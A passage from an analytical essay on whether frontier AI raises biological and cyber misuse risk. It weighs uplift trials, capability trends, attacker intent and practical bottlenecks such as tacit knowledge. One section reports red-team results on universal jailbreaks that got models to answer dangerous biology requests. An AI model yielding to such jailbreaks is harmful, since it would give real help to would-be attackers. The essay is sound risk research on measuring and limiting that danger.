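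In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who gets far into a task also counts at every earlier step. The paper's description of the overall pattern as a positive trend still seems fair.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% chance of some positive effect. Because they chose this analysis after the main result was uninformative, it deserves less trust than a planned one. But it uses far more of the data, and it gives the best available estimate of how much mid-2025 models helped novices in a laboratory.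 A modest benefit is more likely than none, and a fivefold benefit is very unlikely.

The result surprised forecasters and subject experts, who had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would finish. According to METR's post, it led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. Parry and colleagues found that forecasts of biological risk converged after respondents saw the trial's result, but respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, which could have had the same effect.

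The forecasters in that survey also expected the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. If they are right, even the large uplift that this trial makes improbable would have raised the risk only moderately. Someone who already thought a fivefold uplift unlikely should lower their risk estimate only a little.

### How far the trial speaks for newer models

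The trial started with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Whether its result applies to later models depends partly on why the participants failed. Newer models could do better if the participants failed because they got bad advice, but better advice might not help much if they mainly lacked practical skill.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND, uses the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks to look for an explanation. It concentrates on one core task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do on a computer, before doing the work by hand. Among participants with models, the notebooks showed that only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in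 their final attempt, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 41%. The original data had suggested a rate about half that, 21%, because 56 people appeared to have chosen the right materials, and this made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones.

Bad advice from the models explains part of the null result. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts.

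If perfect advice had led all 60 participants with models who requested materials to choose correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, roughly double the actual 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who did choose correctly may also have been the more capable participants. Those 25 would still have had to complete the other core tasks. The reanalysis is a good reason not to apply the trial's result to 2026 models, but it doesn't show that those models would produce a large uplift.

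The participants may also have used the models less well than a determined attacker would. All of them had four hours of training in using language models, yet 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose what went wrong. This may matter less than it seems, since neither heavier use nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* warns against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because users will become more skilled and developers will build better tools.

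Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the necessary materials, and they didn't have to combine the tasks into a single project. These advantages probably raised success rates in both groups, so they don't show whether the uplift from AI would be larger or smaller outside the trial.

The result also applies only to novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. If so, a model could give real uplift to this smaller but more capable group despite a null result among novices.

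That review, from September 2026, still relies on the Active Site trial for its evidence on laboratory work, and no comparable trial of 2026 models has appeared. METR's post proposes running such trials about twice a year. The first trial cost $1.9 million, mostly in fixed costs, so adding another model is fairly cheap. But a repeat at the same size would have the same weakness if success remained as rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from a base rate of 6.6%, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had.

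## Whether capability is the factor that changes fastest

An uplift trial shows how much models helped people at one time, but a risk estimate also has to be updated as conditions change. Someone who thinks attacks are rare mainly because few people want to carry them out could still give test results a lot of weight if capability were the main thing changing. The claim that capability accounts for most of the risk needs different evidence from the claim that it accounts for most of the change in risk.

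### Level and change

The factors in a risk estimate are multiplied together, so halving any one of them halves the risk, and it makes little sense to ask which one accounts for most of it. People who call intent the most important factor usually mean that the risk is low because few people want to attack. That could be true for decades, but if the number of willing attackers stayed the same, intent couldn't explain a rise in the risk.

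Changes are easier to divide up, because the proportional changes in the factors multiply to give the proportional change in the risk. In an invented case, greater capability multiplies the risk by 10 over a few years, wider access to models by 1.5 and growing interest among attackers by 1.2, while better safeguards multiply it by 0.3:

10 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.3 = 5.4

The risk is now 5.4 times what it was. Without the rise in capability, it would have fallen by almost half.

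Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each factor's share of the change can be calculated. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in its models of cyberattacks. In the invented case, capability accounts for about 56% of the total movement, safeguards for 29% (in the opposite direction), access for 10% and intent for less than 5%.

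These shares don't depend on the initial level of risk. If the yearly chance of an attack was 1 in 100,000, it is now 5.4 in 100,000, and the shortage of willing attackers may still be the main reason it is so low. Actor-centred and capability-anchored analysts could therefore both be right, the first about the level of risk and the second about the trend.

### The argument for watching capability

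People more often assume that capability drives the change in risk than argue for it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers have, comes close to arguing for it when it recommends that developers use a model's capability level as a proxy for real-world risk. But it recommends this for convenience. A full assessment is difficult because it would have to cover the cost of adopting the technology, the resources of attackers and defenders, and the size of the harm.

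The stronger argument, that capability is a good guide to changes in risk because little else is changing, is a reconstruction and not anyone's published position. It needs four premises:

- Other factors, such as attackers' interest, safeguards and software security, change slowly.
- They don't change in response to capability.
- Test scores rise in step with the help an attacker could actually get.
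- No other step in an attack puts a ceiling on what greater capability can add.

In one respect, this argument depends less on the tests being accurate than a risk figure does. If a test overstates useful capability by the same factor every year, it still gives the correct proportional change from one year to the next.

### How fast capability and access are changing

The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) has some of the best data on the rate of change. The institute, a government body that tests leading models, estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its hacking tasks, then calculates the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly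 sixfold a year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

The trend doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving out any one of them moves the earlier estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks, because only six take experts eight hours or more and the newest models complete nearly all of them. The institute also cautions that the results don't show how well models would do against real systems with active defences.

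Biology scores have risen more slowly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers a set of more than 280 open-ended questions on which experts, mostly biologists with PhDs, scored 38%. Models scored about 40% below the experts in 2022 and about 60% above them in 2025, so their scores rose from roughly 23% to 61%, a factor of 2.7 in three years. Part of the difference from cyber comes from the units, because a quiz score can't go above 100%, while the length of a task has no limit. The best models already score above 80% on questions about failed experiments, so they can't double that score.

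Access is changing quickly too. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025. Another open-weight model, Kimi K3, soon overtook the ones in that comparison, but British and American government testers found it far behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. These findings are compatible because, when the leading models improve faster, a model can be fewer months behind them and still have a larger capability gap to close.

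Prices have fallen faster than any of the scores have risen. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, at their developers' advertised prices. The two have similar ability on the institute's short tasks, and DeepSeek's model came out five months later. But a factor can change very fast and add almost nothing to the risk. A 45-fold fall in price could matter a great deal to a criminal who attacks thousands of companies, but it would hardly matter to someone who spends months planning a single biological attack, because they could already afford $12.50 per task.

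### How fast the other factors are changing

Some safeguards have improved faster than capability. The UK AI Security Institute looks for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to answer many kinds of dangerous requests. For one leading model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply one that worked on biological requests. For another, released six months later, doing so took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

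That comparison involves only two models, and the expert eventually got past the safeguards, as the institute has with every system it has tested. A novice would need far longer, but simple, widely known jailbreaks worked on some other recent models. The institute found almost no correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, which seemed to depend mostly on how much effort the developer had put into safeguards. The improvement can also be temporary, since a safeguard on a closed model does little once an open-weight model can give the same help.

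Software security changes much more slowly, and lately it has worsened. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's report on the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches. Organisations patched 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers have exploited, down from 38%. The typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to deal with, which may explain some of the delay. Attackers got in through such flaws in 31% of breaches, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, so slow patching adds to the risk.

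The American rules on screening DNA orders have barely changed. Companies that make DNA can check their customers and the sequences they order for signs of danger. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how this practice grew through a series of reactions after scientists made poliovirus from scratch in 2002. A 2024 White House framework sets screening conditions, but only for federally funded work. In May 2025 a presidential order called for a revision within 90 days, as Legis1 reports. The revision was still to come in September 2026, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page of ASPR, the responsible health agency. Many suppliers screen voluntarily, so the delay doesn't show whether they screen more orders than they used to.

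Recorded attempts are the hardest to turn into a rate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) notes that Anthropic's September 2026 threat report was its first to document misuse that could support work on biological weapons. Google reported that one user tried to create a guide to developing such a weapon. The increase from no published cases to a few could mean that more people are trying, or that the companies have more users or are searching harder for misuse.

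The number of states with offensive biological weapons programmes has gone down. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), put the peak at ten, in the late 1970s. The US government says that two countries, Russia and North Korea, have such programmes now, and it has concerns about Iran and China.

The changes are easier to compare as multiples:

| Measure | Change | Period |
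|---|---|---|
| Length of cyber tasks that models complete | × 5.9 | one year, at the February 2026 rate |
| Score on biology questions | × 2.7 | 2022 to 2025 |
| Price of the same cyber tasks | ÷ 45 | five months, one pair of models |
| Expert time to get past biology safeguards | × 40 | six months, one pair of models |
| Median time to patch a software flaw | × 1.3 | one year |
| US framework for DNA screening | no revision | May 2025 to September 2026 |
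| State biological weapons programmes | from ten to between two and four | late 1970s to 2025 |

Capability isn't the fastest-changing factor in the table, since the price comparison and the best safeguard result both show larger changes in less time. The figures do support the narrower claim that capability is rising faster than the defences outside AI developers' control, such as patching and DNA screening.

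The other factors react too. Developers have strengthened safeguards because of test results, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects capability thresholds to change as society's infrastructure adapts to AI. The timing matters, because defences need to adapt before attackers can use the new ability. For cyber, the lag of open-weight models gives defenders roughly 4 to 7 months. A patch that takes 43 days fits easily into that time, but most of the flaws on the government's list didn't get patched at all. The revision of the DNA framework has already taken 16 months. The institute hasn't published a comparable lag for biology, but 16 months is twice the upper end of the four-to-eight-month general lag in its 2025 report.

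### How much faster capability adds to the risk

When the length of cyber tasks rises sixfold, risk may rise by a different factor. To estimate the effect on risk, Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage. Human experts and language models estimated how these factors would change if attackers had an AI with given scores on two hacking benchmarks.

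No factor contributed the most in all nine models. A factor that mattered a great deal in one type of attack could be unimportant in another, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. These results are consistent with the capability argument, because every change in the models comes from AI capability. Attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and defenders don't adapt. But the results suggest that the invented case at the start was too simple, because greater capability changes the number of attackers and the damage as well as the chance of success. An analyst who applies a test result only to the chance of success will miss part of its effect.

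The sizes of these effects are very uncertain. Most of the estimates came from language models playing the part of experts. Nine human experts assessed one type of ransomware attack, and their estimates of the rise in risk were much larger than the models' estimates, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

There may also be a limit to how much capability can add to the risk. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting good instructions and, with them, a 1% chance of carrying them out by hand. The overall chance of success is 0.2%. If the attacker were certain to get good instructions, it would rise fivefold, to 1%. Beyond that point, test scores could keep rising while the risk stayed the same, unless models also helped with the practical work.

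Some evidence from biology fits this pattern. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). In the Active Site trial, where people had to do the laboratory work, the best estimate was a success rate about 1.4 times as high. The studies used different models and tasks, so the gap isn't a clean measure of the ceiling. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts the two results and argues that the steps an attacker still has to complete matter as much as what the AI can do.

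The institute also reports internal studies in which novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Active Site found no such link in the task of growing cells. The institute's report gives no success rates, so it is hard to tell how well novices can do with a model at best, or whether newer models are raising that limit.

### Whether talk about AI changes what attackers want

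People's beliefs about AI may change their intent, even if the beliefs are false. Writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Nathan Paxton argues that such beliefs could lead states towards biological weapons. States want these weapons to serve larger goals, such as security or prestige, so their interest in the weapons changes when those goals do. Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act on their reading of ambiguous signals, usually assume the worst about rivals and let suspicion in one area spread to others.

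Paxton applies this to the United States and China. Prominent Americans want to keep China from sharing in their country's AI advantages, while leading voices say AI has a 10–25% chance of ending humanity. Chinese leaders could see their exclusion as a threat. They might then become more suspicious of American intentions on biological weapons too, and each side's precautions could look aggressive to the other.

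If he is right, the risk could rise before any model has given anyone useful help. In the invented case, raising the multiplier for intent from 1.2 to 3 takes the total from 5.4 to 13.5. Capability tests wouldn't detect that increase, and making models refuse more requests wouldn't prevent it.

The historical record gives this argument limited support. Cross and Carus note that the life sciences have advanced enormously without a matching rise in state programmes, and conclude that "capabilities are not being translated into intent". They also describe something close to a test of Paxton's mechanism. For about a decade, Russia has spread false claims that the United States and others run biological weapons programmes. If suspicion alone were enough to start a programme, some country should have responded with one, but they know of no evidence that any did.

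This is reassuring only if someone would have noticed. Cross and Carus themselves stress that these programmes are very secret and that Western intelligence badly underestimated the Soviet one. Their article also came out in October 2025, before the most capable current models and the public arguments about them.

Their history even contains some support for Paxton. The Allied programmes of the Second World War responded to a feared German programme that was less advanced than the Allies thought. Scientific advisers helped start several programmes because they saw that biological weapons were possible in theory, though they had only vague ideas about how militaries would use them. In those cases, belief in a capability came before any clear need for it. But most of those programmes began before the 1975 ban on biological weapons, and Cross and Carus think poor military usefulness now puts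 states off more than the ban does. To restart large programmes, news about AI would probably have to convince states that the weapons are militarily useful, as well as raise suspicion.

There is even less evidence for criminals and terrorists. In Murray and colleagues' models, AI generally draws in more cybercriminals, and Righetti allows for a doubling of willingness in his model of bioterrorism, but these are judgements about how people would react. Developers could test them by publishing every year the number of serious attempts per million users, using the same detection methods each time.

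## Intent: the case for starting from the attacker

Researchers who study terrorism usually begin a threat assessment with an actor, such as a named group or a certain kind of lone attacker. They consider the actor's intent (what it wants, and whether an attack would help), its capability (skill, money and equipment) and its opportunity (access to a target, and enough time before the police notice). They also look at which weapons it has chosen before and which easier ones it could use instead. A new AI model may increase the actor's capability, which is just one part of this assessment.

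### Where the formula comes from

Defence analysts often shorten this to "threat = capability × intent". Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces the formula to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer on Cold War disarmament. Singer wrote it as "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent", which described how threatened a state feels based on its guesses about a rival. The shorter version drops "perception" and "estimated", so it can look like a calculation from two measured quantities.

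Because the terms multiply, the threat disappears if either one is zero. Greenhough's example is the fall of the Soviet Union, which removed the intent but not the weapons. But in 1991 the US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar started a programme to secure and destroy those weapons, partly because poorly paid guards might let someone else get them. If a capability spreads to people nobody has assessed, the estimate of the original actor's intent doesn't apply to them.

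In the formula for expected harm, N × w × s × e × D, intent corresponds to w, capability to s and opportunity mostly to e. An actor-centred analyst tries to estimate these terms separately for each kind of actor, because the same AI model might help one kind a great deal and another hardly at all.

### What attackers have chosen

Most terrorist groups are cautious about new weapons, according to CSIS's July 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. A failed experiment wastes scarce money, embarrasses the group and can expose its members. Guns and several types of bomb work well enough, and attackers used them in over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. When groups do innovate, they tend to find new uses for ordinary things. The September 11 attackers combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attack. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA controlled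 bombs with a cheap Swiss timer made to remind drivers when their parking ran out.

If this pattern holds, terrorists will mostly use AI for things they already do. CSIS expects the largest effects in areas such as propaganda and recruitment, along with a modest gain in competence among low-level attackers. Early cases are consistent with this. Indian investigators reportedly say that a man accused over a bombing in Delhi in November 2025 had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making explosives. Former members of Boko Haram, a militant group in Nigeria, have described using AI to plan attacks and design explosives, but not to work on weapons of mass destruction. However, these cases don't show whether attackers prefer familiar methods or are limited to them, because a group that wanted a biological weapon but found that the models of the time couldn't or wouldn't help would have left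 the same evidence.

Cyberattacks are a better test of what attackers prefer because the means have been available for longer. Criminals have used hacking tools on a large scale for years, and in 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists wanted to use them too. Nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Lack of skill may partly explain this, since destroying things by hacking is harder than stealing data. But well-funded groups could have hired help and apparently didn't.

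Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) argue that assessments of new technology should include the social and political setting in which states and violent groups choose weapons. Their article predates the current models, but this advice doesn't depend on what the models can do. CSIS takes a similar approach by distinguishing between kinds of actor. Groups with a political cause have a reason for restraint, because an epidemic could kill many of their supporters. This was true even of the Islamic State. States that sponsor terrorists generally prefer limited attacks that they can deny, and may not want to give a proxy abilities they can't control.

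CSIS makes an exception for cults and nihilistic individuals. The FBI now uses the term "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who act mainly out of hatred of society and want it to collapse. Many of them want mass casualties, and they have no supporters to lose. Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that sought biological weapons, also falls under this exception. Averaging intent over all terrorists therefore isn't much use for estimating biological risk. Even if the politically motivated majority had no interest in causing an epidemic, the risk would still depend on how many nihilists there are and what they can do.

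### Forecasts of attacks that didn't happen

Experts have predicted unconventional attacks before, and the outcomes have made the field wary of alarming forecasts. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, Lugar (2005) asked 132 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security for their forecasts, and 85 replied.

| Type of attack | Median, next 5 years | Median, next 10 years | Average, next 10 years |
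|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological terrorist attack | 10% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack | 15% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radioactive "dirty bomb" affecting much of a city | 25% | 40% | 39.8% |

Lugar put the combined risk as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of these attacks had happened almost two decades later. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq did set off bombs containing chlorine in 2006 and 2007, but the explosions killed people and the gas apparently did not.

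Booker and colleagues couldn't work out how Lugar had arrived at 50% and 70%. Combining the four medians as if the types of attack were independent gives 48% and 67%, which is close, but Lugar warned against that method. He also said the survey wasn't a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found that most documents citing it ignored this caution. The 50% figure still circulates. Righetti, for example, repeats it as the experts' estimate.

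Ten years without an attack is only moderate evidence against the forecasts. If the medians were right and the types of attack were independent, there was about a one-in-three chance of no attack in ten years. A sceptic who put the combined risk at 10% would have given that outcome a 90% chance, so the likelihood ratio in the sceptic's favour is about 2.8. Over 19 years without an attack, at the same rates, it would be about 7. This is reason to doubt the survey, but it doesn't show that the risk was negligible.

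The survey also raises doubts about the actor-centred approach. Lugar chose security specialists whose judgement he respected, the same sort of people an actor-centred estimate relies on. Their estimates of the chance of a major biological attack within five years ranged from zero to more than 75%. Most of them also thought their countries spent too little on preventing proliferation, and people who work on a danger may tend to rate it highly.

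Planning exercises have also relied on exaggerated assumptions. The researcher Milton Leitenberg criticised Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise that imagined a smallpox attack, for assuming that each infected person would infect ten others, when the historical average was three (summarised in Carnegie Endowment, 2006). Starting from a single case, the third round of infection would produce 1,000 new cases at the assumed rate and 27 at the historical average.

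### Attackers who adapt

A terrorist might choose a different city when engineers strengthen the buildings in one, whereas where an earthquake strikes doesn't depend on such defences. This makes it risky to give each method of attack a fixed probability and multiply. The National Academies criticised the US government's bioterrorism risk assessment in 2008, and Brown and Cox wrote in 2011 about attackers who adapt to defences.

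Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group can choose between two methods, one expected to kill ten people and the other nine. An analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that it will choose the deadlier method, so she expects 9.8 deaths. A new defence then makes that method useless. If she keeps the 80% unchanged, her estimate falls to 1.8 deaths. But the group can switch to the other method, so the right figure is nine.

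When AI makes a method of attack easier, some of the people who take it up would otherwise have attacked in another way. For them, the added harm is only the difference between the two attacks. That difference might be small for a group that switches from one kind of bomb to a slightly better one, but for a person who switches from a rifle to a virus that causes an epidemic, it would be almost all of the epidemic's harm.

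Righetti, who cites both the National Academies and Brown and Cox, notes that analysts have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism even with similar models. Drawing on this literature, he advises keeping models simple, including a written discussion of the threat and showing a representative range of expert opinion. These steps don't solve the problem that attackers adapt, but they make it easier for a reader to find and change the assumption about attackers' choices.

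### Two worlds with the same record

The main inference of the actor-centred approach is that there have been few attacks, so few people must want to carry them out. Two invented worlds show where this can go wrong. In one, 1,000 people are willing to attempt a biological attack over some period, but each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. In the other, an average of only 0.2 people are willing in the same period, or one every five periods, but each is highly skilled and has a 1 in 2 chance.

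| | Many unskilled plotters | Few skilled plotters |
|---|---|---|
| Willing people, on average | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| Chance of success for each | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Expected successful attacks | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of no successful attack | 90% | 90% |
| Expected successes after a tenfold uplift | 1.0 | at most 0.2 |
| Chance of at least one success after the uplift | 63% | at most 18% |

Before the uplift, a period without successful attacks is equally likely in both worlds. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so even a very long record of no attacks gives an analyst no evidence about which world she lives in. If AI made success ten times as likely, expected attacks would rise tenfold in the world with many unskilled plotters, but could at most double in the world with a few skilled ones, because nobody's chance of success can go above 100%.

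This matters even if an analyst thinks there are probably few plotters. If she gives the world with many plotters only a 10% chance, her expected number of attacks after the uplift is up to 0.28 (0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.2), nearly three times the number before it. More than a third of that figure comes from the many-plotter world.

### Evidence that could tell the worlds apart

Failed attempts are the most useful evidence. The world with many unskilled plotters would have about 1,000 failures per period, and the world with few skilled ones would have about one every ten periods. Even if the authorities discovered only 1% of attempts, they would expect to find ten per period in the first world and almost none in the second. A thorough search that found nothing would be strong evidence that few people are trying.

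A lack of attempts doesn't necessarily mean that few people are willing. Someone who would like to cause an epidemic but expects to fail may never order a chemical or open a textbook. If most of the 1,000 feel that way, the police will find equally little in both worlds. An analyst therefore also needs evidence about people who considered such an attack and gave up. This could come from seized documents, interrogations, interviews with former members, online discussions or requests to AI models, such as the misuse attempts that Anthropic reported in 2026.

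Another approach is to study people who already have the skill, since difficulty can't explain their restraint. Righetti estimates that there are about 150,000 people with PhDs in laboratory biology and that about a fifth of them, or about 30,000, could make a virus such as influenza. Suppose that number had stayed constant for 20 years, that a fifth of attempts would have caused an epidemic, and that nobody would have been caught. No such attack has happened. With 95% confidence, that rules out an attempt rate above about 25 per million skilled people a year.

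This limit is much looser than it may seem. Righetti's model includes about 20 million people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. If 25 in a million were willing, that would be 500 people a year. Righetti's own figure for this group is 0.03 per million, or fewer than one person a year. The absence of attacks by skilled biologists is compatible with both numbers, so it can't settle how many new attackers a good AI laboratory coach would create.

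The weapons that skilled attackers choose instead of biological ones may be more informative. More than half of the 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks between 1993 and 2005 had attended university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees. People with that education could have tried to learn biology, but they used bombs and aircraft. This supports the view that politically motivated groups prefer conventional weapons. It is weaker evidence about people who want as many deaths as possible, because these attackers belonged to organised movements with political aims.

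### How the capability-anchored side replies

One reply is that data on intent are too poor to rely on heavily. Attacks are rare, governments keep much of what they know about plots secret, and outside analysts have to use their judgement. Righetti, for example, assumes rates too small for anyone to check directly: each year, 0.3 in a million biology PhDs would try to make a virus, compared with 0.03 in a million science and engineering graduates and 0.01 in a million other people.

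This is a good reason to collect better data on intent, but it doesn't justify leaving intent out. Every risk estimate assumes some value for intent, even if the analyst doesn't state it. Righetti's figures show how much that value affects the estimate. In his scenario where AI coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning, the number of people able to make a virus and escape detection rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly probability of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the people who gain this ability are in groups he assumes are less willing to attack than the PhDs.

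A second reply is that past attackers may not resemble the people AI enables. CSIS explains the caution of terrorist groups partly by what an organisation has to lose, but the people who would gain most from an AI coach are individuals without a team of experts. A lone nihilist has no network to expose or supporters to disappoint, so many of the reasons past groups were cautious don't apply, although the work is still difficult.

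Righetti's model partly allows for this by doubling the willingness of people without PhDs. Multiplying his central values without that doubling gives a yearly probability about 40% lower. If these people instead became as willing as those with PhDs, at 0.3 per million, the probability would be about six times higher than with the doubling. The two alternatives differ by a factor of about ten, even though the AI's abilities are the same in both.

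Willingness also depends on how long an attack takes to prepare. Righetti estimates how long would-be attackers persist from sources including past bomb plots, terrorists' preparations such as firearms training, and a survey of experts and forecasters. He roughly checks the results against gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. He estimates that of those who keep going for a month, 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. If AI cut a year's work to three months, four times as many would last long enough to finish, and most of them would have given up without AI and seemed to have weak intent.

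The actor-centred side can answer that the same figures show how little effort most attackers will make when easier weapons are available. Even if the work took one year instead of two, more than nine in ten of those who had kept going for a month would still give up before finishing. Righetti himself concludes that, to greatly increase the number of successful attacks, an AI model would probably have to help people who would otherwise give up after three to six months. A high score on a quiz is poor evidence that a model meets this demanding standard.

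People outside government may not be able to determine how many such attackers there are. Intelligence agencies know about failed plots they don't make public, and AI developers can see requests that the agencies usually can't. An agency that knows of many attempts that failed for lack of skill has good reason to give a high test score more weight than outside analysts do, while one that has searched hard and found almost none has reason to give it less.

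## Practical bottlenecks and severity

An attacker who is willing to try still has to complete every step to succeed. If an AI model helps with only one step, the most it can add to the attacker's chance of success depends on how likely the attacker was to complete that step without it.

### The limit on help with one step

Suppose a task has three steps, and a person would pass them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The chance of passing all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. Perfect help with the first step raises its probability to 1 and doubles the overall chance, to 2%. Perfect help with the last step raises the overall chance tenfold, to 10%. If p is the probability of passing a step without help,

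largest possible multiplier from help with that step = 1 / p

Even a model that gets full marks on a test of the first step can't do more than double the overall chance. A high score therefore matters in proportion to how hard the tested step is for the person getting help.

The control group in an uplift trial gives a direct estimate of p. In the Active Site trial, for example, 55.3% of the people with only the internet grew cells, so no AI could have multiplied the success rate at that task by more than about 1.8.

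The limit also varies greatly with skill. Righetti cites an assessment in which 12 experts gave novices a 0–5% chance of succeeding at the laboratory work and highly skilled people a 55–75% chance. On those figures, perfect help would multiply a skilled person's chance at this stage by less than 2, but a novice's by at least 20.

These calculations need one correction. The p that counts is the pass rate among people who would get through all the other steps, and they are probably abler than average. Righetti estimates that about 20% of novices could handle the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, such as avoiding detection. He argues that novices who could also do the laboratory work would do better than that, and raises the figure to 50%, which lowers the limit from 5 to 2. (The table behind his results uses 26%, which would put it near 4.)

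Nobody knows p well for the steps where it matters most. Righetti rates two parts of the work as hard, finding a virus that would spread and making it in the laboratory. He describes the evidence on both as limited and expert agreement as only medium. Perfect help could multiply novices' success at a step by at most 10 if they pass it 10% of the time without help, but by up to 100 if they pass it 1% of the time.

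### Tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) thinks the hardest part of developing bioweapons is acquiring tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn through practice and that written instructions can't fully convey. *Barriers to Bioweapons* examines past programmes, including the American, Soviet and South African ones, and concludes that having the right information and experts didn't guarantee success. Much depended on how managers organised the work. Secrecy hindered the programmes because it kept people from sharing what they knew.

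*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* uses the Soviet anthrax plant in Kazakhstan as one of its main examples. Even after the weapon's designers came to help, the plant took three more years to adapt the process to its own equipment, staff and local conditions, and the result differed from the original weapon. The designers of the Soviet smallpox weapon also had to be on site before another facility could produce it.

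Some tacit knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not know which of their actions make an experiment work. Other people learn it by working next to them for a long time. A team also develops knowledge that no single member has, and most of it disappears when the team breaks up. An organisation's habits and ways of reasoning affect results too. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that no individual can have all the knowledge used to make a weapon.

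The stages of the work also have to fit together. Each requires different skills and can spoil what the previous one produced, and both the American and Soviet programmes sometimes had contamination problems they couldn't solve. Living organisms also evolve and react unpredictably to handling, so Lentzos and colleagues consider the skill to work with them a greater barrier than getting hold of them.

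Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even error-free instructions are only written information, and that using them takes laboratory skill and the expertise to adjust them to local conditions. AI developers might answer that a model can talk a novice through each difficulty, but she thinks people who expect AI to remove the barrier have defined tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of tips that someone could write down.

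Her argument is strongest for the weapons she studied, which teams made in large quantities. It is weaker for a contagious virus, which can spread without being produced on an industrial scale. Righetti also notes that many claims about tacit knowledge rely on cases from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory methods have become simpler. The experts he interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle to make a virus outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses and materials. Several said that new students need months of supervision to learn this work. Others said that talent varies and some novices would learn quickly, which matters for a risk estimate because one fast learner could be enough.

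If practical skill is the narrowest bottleneck, a model that only supplies information can't add much to the risk. But under the 1/p rule, a model that improved practical skill could add a great deal, because so few people pass that step now. Someone persuaded by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley should give quiz scores less weight and hands-on trials more.

### Aum Shinrikyo

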